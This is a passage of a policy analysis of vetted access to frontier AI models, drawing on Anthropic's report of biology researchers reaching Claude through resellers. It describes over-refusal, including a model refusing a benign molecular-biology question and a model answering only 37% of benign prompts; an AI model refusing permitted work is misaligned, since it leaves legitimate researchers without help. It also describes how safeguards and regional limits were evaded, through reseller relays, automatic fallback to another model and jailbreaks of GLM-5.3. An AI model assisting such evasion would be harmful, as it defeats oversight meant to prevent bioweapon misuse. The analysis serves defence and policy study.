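Hosting the model limited the damage. Nobody reported that the group had obtained the weights, so Anthropic could end the group's access by closing the route, which Meta could not do once LLaMA was on BitTorrent. But Anthropic had to notice the intruders before it could act, and they had reportedly been using Mythos for two weeks. If their requests really were harmless, monitoring for cyberattacks would not have flagged them, and Anthropic would have needed to notice that unauthorized people were using the vendor's access.

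The rules Anthropic now sets for Red Team customers would be a good starting point for its own contractors. Anthropic could limit each contractor to a named team, require background checks and let staff connect only from managed computers. It could also give contractors a model with all its safeguards on unless the job requires otherwise. Anthropic may do some of this already, but its published conditions apply to applicants, so customers can't tell whether it holds contractors to the same standard.

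Vetting also introduces risks from suppliers. Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* names Persona as the company that checks users' identities, and Willison reported in April that OpenAI used Persona too. A serious flaw at Persona could let impostors into both programs, even if each developer had chosen its members well.

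## Scientists who reached Claude through resellers

A virologist in China, Russia or Iran can't join Anthropic's vetted programs because the company doesn't serve those countries. Some scientists in excluded regions use its models anyway. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 10, 2026) described five biology projects whose users had evaded the company's regional limits and tried to hide who they were or what they were doing. At least two of the projects used resellers, businesses that pass on access to a model, often to people the developer doesn't serve.

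Anthropic called the users "working scientists" and said it was not claiming they meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries because identifying them could endanger them. It banned them for evading its regional limits and disguising their work, though it had not established what the work was for.

### The five projects

The first case began in May 2026, when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application and every exchange connected with it. The applicants wanted to make chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause months of severe pain, spread more easily and evade immune defenses. They appeared from the application to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute. Anthropic later found that the research was going ahead anyway and that Claude had helped edit its write-ups, which emphasized the functions the altered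 virus had lost. Two of the project's goals are among the seven outcomes in the July US policy on gain-of-function research, and a US federal agency probably couldn't fund such work.

In the second case, a researcher whose institutional background Anthropic considered credible exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks to study how bird flu adapts to mammals and why it causes severe disease outside the lungs. This knowledge could help health officials recognize a dangerous natural strain early, but the planned experiments could also create a dangerous strain. The plans were at a very early stage, though the research group probably already had samples of the virus.

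Anthropic's classifiers blocked the bird flu researcher from using its stronger models, so the researcher used only Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, from Anthropic's weakest class. Anthropic described the help as mainly clerical and much less than a stronger model would have given. Its examples include study design, which is more than clerical work, but neither model could do expert-level biology.

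The third case was another grant application, for orthopoxvirus research at a state-associated infectious disease laboratory with high-containment facilities. Orthopoxviruses are the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The applicants wanted to identify genes that help these viruses disable immune defenses, and to confirm that removing one makes the virus milder. The findings could help in designing a vaccine, but could also help someone who wants to preserve the gene or move it to another virus.

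Claude Opus 5 drafted the whole orthopoxvirus application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis, the experiments and the statistical plan. The classifiers allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. An American virologist with an ordinary account could presumably have got the same draft without breaking any rule.

The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins, which can't spread from person to person. In one, a researcher in a state-supported program built a catalog of venom molecules and software for designing improved versions. The stated goal was to develop new painkillers, antidepressants and other medicines, but some of the molecules act on targets involved in paralysis. International export controls cover the parent toxins because they could be used as incapacitating agents.

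In the other toxin case, a researcher redesigned several toxins on a computer for a national research program, again with mostly medical aims. The work also covered a protein from a hemorrhagic fever virus. The researcher told Claude to describe some of these proteins vaguely in quarterly progress reports. The researcher may have been trying to hide something, though scientists also keep unpublished work vague to protect it from competitors.

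The classifiers let most of both toxin projects through. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifiers to keep novices from making known mass-casualty weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new compounds. It did not separately estimate how much Claude helped either project, but wrote that the help across all the dual-use cases ranged "from document curation to true research assistance and acceleration". None of the five projects used Claude Fable or Mythos. Anthropic did not take the projects as evidence that a biological threat was imminent.

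### How the scientists got access

A reseller holds accounts that appear to belong to customers in a permitted country and forwards other people's requests through them. The developer sees the reseller's account but not the scientist using it. In the orthopoxvirus case, one such account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. Mixing their conversations in one account makes suspicious patterns harder to find, because Anthropic argues that sophisticated misuse often becomes visible only when someone reads a single user's conversations together.

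The chikungunya request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. The platform reached Claude through a service with zero data retention, which hid what its users asked. Its developers also used Claude, through resellers and fake accounts, to help build it. They described academic researchers as customers sensitive to Claude's refusals, and arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, points out that Anthropic didn't say which model this was or whether it answered.

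Anthropic banned the accounts in May and worked with partners to take down the relay networks. The operator returned within days and soon had consumer subscriptions under new identities.

The other three scientists may not have needed a reseller. The bird flu researcher connected through a rented server in the United States, and Anthropic wrote only that the two toxin researchers had evaded its regional limits.

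All five used general accounts and models that any customer in a supported country could have bought, rather than an approved research channel, and nobody had vetted them as biologists. In the unauthorized use of Mythos Preview, by contrast, someone reportedly used a contractor's access to a restricted model. Four of the five biology cases date from May, before Anthropic had enrolled anyone in its Life Sciences Verification Program, so they are no test of its vetting. The cases show that scientists with no permitted way to use American models will go to some trouble to use them, and that an ordinary account disguises these scientists fairly well.

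According to Anthropic, the chikungunya platform's users were still reaching Claude after the bans in May, through partners with zero data retention arrangements. This was the closest thing to a failure of a privileged channel.

Resellers also help rival AI companies copy Claude. They often save customers' exchanges without telling them, and some sell the transcripts to laboratories that use them to train their own models. Anthropic reported distillation campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February 2026. It attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, whose campaign peaked at nearly 3 million a day from over 3,500 fraudulent accounts. It also accused MiniMax of running its own reseller through a shell company, and Moonshot of secretly passing its customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot declined to comment to CNN, McPhillips reports in *Anthropic says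 it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Claude's safeguards don't carry over to a copy, so successful distillation could give others a capable model that answers requests Claude refuses. A virologist who drafts a grant application through a reseller may also be handing over her unpublished ideas.

### Affiliation and evasion as evidence

Anthropic could establish that the scientists had broken its rules on location, but not what they intended. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told the *New York Times* about the chikungunya case, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, in *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). He added that gain-of-function work at a military institution was concerning. NBC News, quoted by Common Dreams, reported that in every case Anthropic suspected the scientists of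 having ties to an excluded country's government or military, deliberately concealing their location and identity, or both.

Neither the pathogens studied nor a military affiliation is strong evidence of a weapons program. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder that all the pathogens in these cases are current public health threats somewhere in the world, so studying them "is not suspicious on its own". He also doesn't think a military affiliation is conclusive, because the US military studies diseases that could infect its troops too.

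Evasion is a little more informative, but it depends on what the scientist was hiding. In an excluded country, a vaccine developer and a weapons scientist both have to disguise their location to use Claude, so hiding it is weak evidence of which one a user is. Koblentz said evasion could mean that someone wanted to keep the research secret, or only that scientists wanted the best tools for their work and careers. An expert in AI and biosecurity, speaking anonymously to Gounder, thought the cases were consistent with legitimate researchers getting around geographic blocks to get the same help as American and European colleagues.

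Hiding the substance of research is more worrying than hiding a location, because an honest scientist has less need to do it. Two of the cases show possible signs of this. The chikungunya team described its altered viruses in terms of lost functions, and the toxin researcher wanted vague progress reports. But both have innocent explanations. A mutation that makes a virus better at one thing can make it worse at another, and a team might write about the second effect because it was the more interesting result.

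Koblentz would want to look at a scientist's publications and interests, the institution's affiliations, the source of funding, and other evidence that the country has an active weapons program. These are sensible criteria, but outsiders can't apply them to unnamed people in unnamed countries. Anthropic had a good reason to leave the names out, but as a result only the company and those it briefed can check its judgment.

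Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who reviewed Anthropic's findings before publication, was much less cautious. He told Volz that the findings were examples of "state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading AI models, which goes well beyond anything Anthropic published. His argument for excluding whole countries doesn't depend on that claim. He says that Russia, China and North Korea continue to develop prohibited biological weapons, so the United States must deny their researchers access to these models.

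Anthropic cites a historical example that supports his position. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons program, employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed their work was basic or defensive. If a program today worked the same way, a scientist could answer every question about her intentions honestly and still contribute to a weapon. Susan Monarez, a microbiologist who also reviewed the findings, warned that bad actors could "hide in plain sight" behind seemingly legitimate research.

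Secret programs once employed scientists who didn't know what their work was for. I think this is a good reason not to rely on what individual scientists say about their purpose, but a poor reason to treat them as weapons developers, because the same history would be true of a country whose biologists were all working on vaccines. If honest answers count for nothing, an innocent scientist also has no way to clear herself. The judgment has to rest on evidence about the institution or the program, which Anthropic may not have.

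### Thirty days of activity

Anthropic chose the five cases as illustrations, and it describes the cases throughout its account of misuse as notable and novel rather than typical. To give some idea of the wider picture, it examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 distinct research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential.

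McPhillips described these as about 35 research efforts "with potentially concerning activity", an easy misreading, since Anthropic had said nearly the opposite about most of them. Gounder notes that Anthropic did not identify the projects or say how many had dual-use potential. Anthropic also didn't explain how it decides that an institution is adversarial, or what share of such activity it thinks it can detect.

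Still, this is better evidence about affiliation than any of the five cases, because Anthropic did not pick the projects for being alarming. It looked at institutions it already distrusted and found mostly normal research. A developer that excludes everyone at such institutions will therefore turn away many people doing harmless work. The developer may decide that national security justifies this, but it shouldn't assume that everyone it excludes is a weapons scientist.

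The sample also leaves out any activity that Anthropic could not connect to an institution. Some of the connections it did make relied on what the scientists themselves revealed. In the venom case, the user had shared information with Claude showing that a state program was supporting the research. A careful weapons scientist might ask only general questions and never mention an employer. The sweep could therefore overstate how innocent these users are, or it could simply miss honest scientists who had no reason to describe their institution. Anthropic has published nothing that shows which is more common.

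### Anthropic's argument for trusted user programs

Anthropic concludes that a trusted user program is "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities" because a classifier can't tell from a request to redesign a toxin whether the user wants a painkiller or a poison. The developer therefore needs information about the account and the institution, and must keep records to detect misuse later. Anthropic would still use classifiers to block the most dangerous material.

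*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) proposed giving dual-use answers only to verified users before Anthropic's program existed, and for much the same reason. The toxin cases illustrate the problem, since a classifier strict enough to stop them would also have stopped a great deal of ordinary drug research.

It is much less clear that a trusted user program would have dealt with these five scientists. They couldn't have applied, because Anthropic doesn't serve the regions they were working from. The program would affect them only if Anthropic also removed the program's capabilities from general accounts. Resellers would then have less to sell, but honest users outside the program would lose those capabilities too.

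Anthropic has partly done this with Fable, which passes virology requests to an Opus-class model. But Opus 5 wrote the orthopoxvirus application in an hour. If Anthropic thinks that application should have required vetting, it has to restrict Opus in the same way. If it thinks the help was acceptable, the case is weak evidence for a trusted user program.

Information about an institution may also be less useful than Anthropic suggests. The bird flu researcher had a credible institutional background and the orthopoxvirus applicants had a real laboratory, so a reviewer who looked only at the quality of their science and facilities might well have approved both. The remaining ground for refusal would have been the country or government behind the laboratory. Anthropic's regional policy already excludes users on that ground, and these scientists got around it.

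A trusted user program would help more with resale. When Anthropic bans an anonymous reseller, the operator can open another account the next day. A vetted institute that rented out its access would risk losing it and couldn't easily replace it, and Anthropic would know whom to hold responsible. Data retention would also let Anthropic see whether a team of five was suddenly asking about fifty unrelated projects. A bribed employee or a stolen login could still give a reseller access, but probably on a smaller scale.

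Scientists who can't get help from Claude can also use other models, and the chikungunya platform's developers built a fallback that switched their users to one automatically. A vetted tier at one company may therefore protect the public only from capabilities that competitors' models lack. Anthropic notes that other developers have taken similar steps with their strongest biology models, which would help, but open-weight models have no vetted tier.

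### An investigator with a product to offer

Anthropic detected the activity, judged it, chose which cases to publish and recommended a remedy that it was already providing. On September 1, it announced that it expected to open enrollment in its biology program to scientists soon, and it published the five cases nine days later. The company was also planning to sell shares to the public that fall, according to the Associated Press report in WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*. A reputation for catching dangerous users could help it with investors and governments.

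But parts of the account are embarrassing for Anthropic. It admitted that a banned operator had returned within days, that its classifiers had let through most of the toxin work, and that one of its stronger models had drafted an application for a state laboratory Anthropic meant to exclude. A company that wanted only to advertise its safeguards would probably have left some of this out. Anthropic's interest in the remedy is a reason to want the cases checked by someone else, but it isn't evidence that they are false.

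No American law required Anthropic to build the classifier or publish what it found. Gounder quotes Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, giving the company credit for doing both. Inglesby was more concerned that no government policy requires developers to assess their models for such risks. He told Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous*, that the public needs to know somebody is reviewing the most powerful models for high-end national security risks. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, complained more broadly to the Associated Press that companies like Anthropic and OpenAI have to make "value judgments at societal scale" without democratic oversight.

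Inglesby's proposal would address a model's dangers, but it wouldn't determine whether a particular virologist is a legitimate user. To decide that, a reviewer would need the names that Anthropic withheld, and could then look up the publications, funding and institutional ties on Koblentz's list. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the chikungunya case with government authorities, who are better placed than a company to investigate a foreign military institute and could do so without exposing the scientists. But an innocent scientist in an excluded country would still have nowhere to apply, even if the authorities cleared her.

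## The tests compared, and how many errors they make

The scientists in Anthropic's five biology cases would have passed some tests for a bona fide researcher and failed others. So would more ordinary applicants, such as the five imagined ones in the table below. The virologist and the bug hunter are US citizens. The postdoc has a temporary visa and works in a university virology lab. The answers for the two European rules are for applicants who hold similar positions in the EU. "Yes" means the applicant is eligible, which doesn't guarantee approval.

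| Test | University virologist | Drug company team | Foreign postdoc in a US lab | Independent bug hunter | Nonprofit funded by a company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US export exclusion for one's own results | Yes, if she will publish | Yes, if it will publish | Yes, if the lab will publish | Yes, if he will publish | Yes, unless the funder can block publication |
| June 2026 export order: Fable 5 without a license | Yes | Only US citizens and green-card holders | No | Yes | Only US citizens and green-card holders |
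| EU copyright: data mining that owners can't refuse | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, unless the funder has both control and early access |
| EU platform law: data the public can't see | Yes, to study systemic risks | No | Yes, to study systemic risks | No | Doubtful |
| AlphaFold 3 weights | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, but not for work on the funder's behalf |
| Anthropic's discounted seats | Yes | No | Yes, as a lab member | No | Yes, if a principal investigator leads the lab |
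| OpenAI's vetted biology access | If the university signs | Yes, with the right controls | If the university includes her | No | Yes, with the right controls |
| Anthropic's vetted cybersecurity access | No | Yes, for its security staff | No | Lowest tier only | Yes, for its security staff |

The drug company fails four tests, all of which keep businesses from getting a publisher's text, a platform's data, Google's model or Anthropic's subscriptions for free or at a discount. The other four depend on publication, nationality or security, and a company can do as well on them as a university.

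The bug hunter fails five tests because he isn't affiliated with an institution. It makes sense to refuse him vetted biology access for this reason, since nobody would supervise him. The reason is weaker under copyright law, because one person mining web pages for science threatens publishers no more than a university doing the same thing.

The virologist and the postdoc get nearly the same answers except under the June order, which depended on nationality.

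Whether the nonprofit qualifies under each rule depends on a different part of its contract with the funder. Suppose a software company pays the nonprofit's whole budget and controls its board, but sees the results only when everyone else does. The nonprofit keeps its copyright privilege and its export exclusion, though it would probably fail the platform law's requirement of independence from commercial interests. If the company starts to receive results a month early, the nonprofit loses the copyright privilege but keeps the export exclusion, as long as the company can't stop it from publishing.

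All of these tests will admit some dangerous people and refuse many honest ones.

### Vetting 20,000 applicants

The number of errors depends heavily on how rare dangerous applicants are. Nobody knows how rare they are in the real programs, so the numbers here are only an illustration.

Suppose 20,000 people apply to a vetted program and 20 of them mean harm. The developer's check catches 90% of the dangerous applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the rest. It stops 18 dangerous people and admits 2, but it also turns away 999 of the 19,980 honest applicants. Under 2% of the 1,017 people the developer refuses are dangerous.

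The check is still useful. One applicant in 1,000 was dangerous, but only about one member in 9,500 is. The reason most refusals are mistakes is that there are so many more honest applicants to make mistakes about. If *p* is the share of applicants who are dangerous, *s* the share of those whom the check catches, and *f* the share of honest applicants it wrongly rejects, then the dangerous share of refusals is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

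| Assumption | Dangerous people admitted | Honest people refused | Dangerous share of refusals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 2 | 999 | 1.8% |
| The check catches only 50% | 10 | 999 | 1.0% |
| The check wrongly rejects only 1% | 2 | 200 | 8.3% |
| 200 applicants mean harm | 20 | 990 | 15.4% |

In every row, a refusal is weak evidence against the person refused. If developers shared lists of rejected applicants and acted on them automatically, they would mostly repeat one another's mistakes.

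The 90% figure is probably too high for the most dangerous applicants, such as a weapons scientist at a real institute. The two of the original 20 who get through are likely to be those with the best cover.

The 5% figure might be too high or too low, but biologists outside a vetted program can face a much higher error rate from the classifiers. The biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio has a set of 542 biology prompts, with one tier of benign questions and another on topics it thinks should be open only to verified researchers. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that one Anthropic model answered only about 37% of the benign prompts in October and 57% in early November. Some of those prompts were deliberately close to the boundary, so an ordinary user would probably see fewer refusals. Still, a program that wrongly rejects 5% of honest biologists may be a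 big improvement for the rest.

In the illustration, the developer refuses about 55 honest people for every dangerous one it stops. It can justify refusing that many if the model could help someone start an epidemic, but not if the worst likely outcome is spam.

An appeal process would correct many of the mistakes but reduce safety somewhat. Suppose a second reviewer looks at all 1,017 refusals, clears 90% of the honest people and mistakenly clears 10% of the dangerous ones. The number of honest people refused falls from 999 to about 100, while the number of dangerous members rises from 2 to nearly 4. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much damage one dangerous member could do.

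### Misuse and theft after approval

Vetting happens once, but an approved account can be misused or stolen at any time afterwards. Suppose a program has 500 member organizations with 75 seats each, the limit in Anthropic's Red Team Access tier. If this happens to one seat in 10,000 each year, the developer should expect 3.75 incidents a year across the 37,500 seats, more than the two bad applicants it admitted. The chance of a year with no incident is 0.9999^37,500, or about 2%.

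The result depends on the number of seats and the yearly incident rate, and the rate is a guess. If one seat in about 19,000 had an incident each year, the program would have two incidents a year, the same as the number of bad applicants. At one in 100,000, it would have an incident every two or three years, and mistakes in vetting would matter more.

The calculation also assumes that incidents are independent, which is unrealistic because one flaw at a shared supplier could expose hundreds of seats at once. A real program might have several years with few or no incidents, then one with many.

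The incident count also doesn't measure how long each incident lasts. The people who got into Mythos Preview through a contractor reportedly had about two weeks of access before the story broke. If each of the 3.75 incidents lasts two weeks, they add up to 7.5 weeks of unauthorized or harmful access a year. Two undetected malicious members would have 104 weeks of access a year between them, so they could cause more harm than the stolen seats even though there are fewer of them.

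Monitoring could reduce that figure much more than better vetting could. If the check caught 95% of dangerous applicants instead of 90%, it would admit one of them instead of two, leaving 52 weeks of access. If monitoring caught both malicious members within two weeks, they would have only four weeks of access between them. But monitoring works only if their requests look different from an honest colleague's, and a careful member who asks nothing unusual could keep access all year.

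Monitoring also produces many false alarms, for the same reason that vetting produces many wrongful refusals. If it wrongly flags one seat in 1,000 each week, a program with 37,500 seats gets about 1,950 false alarms a year and perhaps half a dozen correct flags. A developer that automatically suspended every flagged account would interrupt a lot of honest work. It would do better to have a person review each flag before suspending the account, or to restrict only the most dangerous requests until the review is done.

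Seat limits are a cruder protection. Cutting each organization from 75 seats to 25 would reduce the expected incidents from 3.75 to 1.25 a year, if the rate per seat stayed the same. It would also shut out 50 people at every organization that used its full allowance. Developers could start by removing unused seats, since an idle login helps nobody and its owner may not notice if a thief starts using it. Very tight limits could lead colleagues to share logins, and the developer would then no longer know who was using the model.

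### How soon open-weight models catch up

People whom a developer refuses can eventually get the same capability from open-weight models, which the arithmetic so far leaves out.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared models on an index of general capability. For each major open-weight model, he found the day when a publicly available closed model first matched its score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached Kimi's score 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind closed models.

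Other estimates of the general lag are longer. For January to May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, measured an average lag of four months. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so private tests may give the better estimate.

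Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. That summer, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), had put the lag of its predecessor, GLM-5.2, at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. These estimates use different tests, so they don't show that the gap widened again in the autumn.

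Mythos Preview is the clearest test of what restricting a model achieves. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation measured how far models could get in building attacks on the code that runs web pages in Chrome. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026), Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. By late September, less than six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with similar capabilities had arrived.

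Fasano and his colleagues also used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. The exact figures matter little, though, because anyone with the weights can remove the safeguards.

A restricted tier therefore gives defenders some months, and its value depends on how they use that time. Fasano and colleagues report that members of Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities during the head start. Once a company repairs a flaw and its customers install the repair, a later open-weight model can't exploit it, so a temporary restriction can have a permanent benefit. But a model can still exploit a flaw if the repair hasn't reached users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security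 fixes that were public but not yet in users' browsers into working exploits, at roughly $1,000 each.

The 18 dangerous applicants in the illustration would have to wait about half a year for a similar hacking model. Some would lose interest or get caught in that time, but the check would only delay the rest. A developer can restrict each new model, which keeps the most advanced capabilities out of reach for a while but doesn't stop older ones from spreading.

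A few months' delay helps less in biology. The human immune system can't be patched like a browser, and developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer than a few months. The delay would be useful mainly if governments used it to introduce measures that protect against misuse of any model, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

### The missing figure for biology

No published estimate of the lag in biology seems to be as precise as the ones for cybersecurity. The closest is from the nonprofit SaferAI, which found that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cybersecurity and biology tasks, as reported in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did,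 but its test measured compliance and detail, not whether the answers were correct. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its cybersecurity results.

Honest biologists already use open-weight models when a closed one refuses. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models how a soap-like plant compound helps remove human cells from clinical samples. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, and all four open-weight models answered. A molecular biologist gave the best open-weight answer 85% and the older Claude Opus 5's answer 75%. One of the open-weight answers cost five cents. The test used a single harmless question and one grader, so it is little evidence of which model is better at biology. It shows that a user who is refused can cheaply rent an open-weight model online without owning the hardware to run it.

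### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Stopping a dangerous applicant matters only if the model would have helped them. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the largest public experiment in a biology laboratory on whether models help novices. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The developers' safety classifiers were off.

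The participants worked alone in a real laboratory for eight weeks on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. They had goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The three main tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

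Four people with AI completed all three main tasks (5.2%), as did five people without it (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the group without AI, but this difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People with AI tended to get further through the steps of each task even when they didn't finish. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

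So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62 (a large benefit).

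The trial provides even less evidence about experts, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques. Vetted biology programs are for professionals, and the people in Anthropic's five cases were working scientists. An expert can spot wrong answers and ask better follow-up questions. Someone who already knows how to grow cells might need help only with the design, which a model can do entirely in text. The trial's result is more relevant to the classifiers on general accounts, which Anthropic designed mainly to stop novices.

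It is also a poor guide to later models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations and notebooks to find where the DNA task went wrong. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original analysis counted 56 as having requested the right ones. But many had ordered extra pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempt, and 12 of them succeeded. Bad advice from the models therefore contributed to the failures, as did poor laboratory technique. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes. Better advice on choosing DNA doesn't prove that a novice could finish the laboratory work, so only another trial could settle how much the newer models help.

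METR (2026) says this trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, though it thinks future trials could be faster. Open-weight models catch up with closed ones on general capability within months. Unless trials get much faster, anyone will be able to download a model about as good as a restricted one before researchers learn how much the restricted one helps people in the laboratory.
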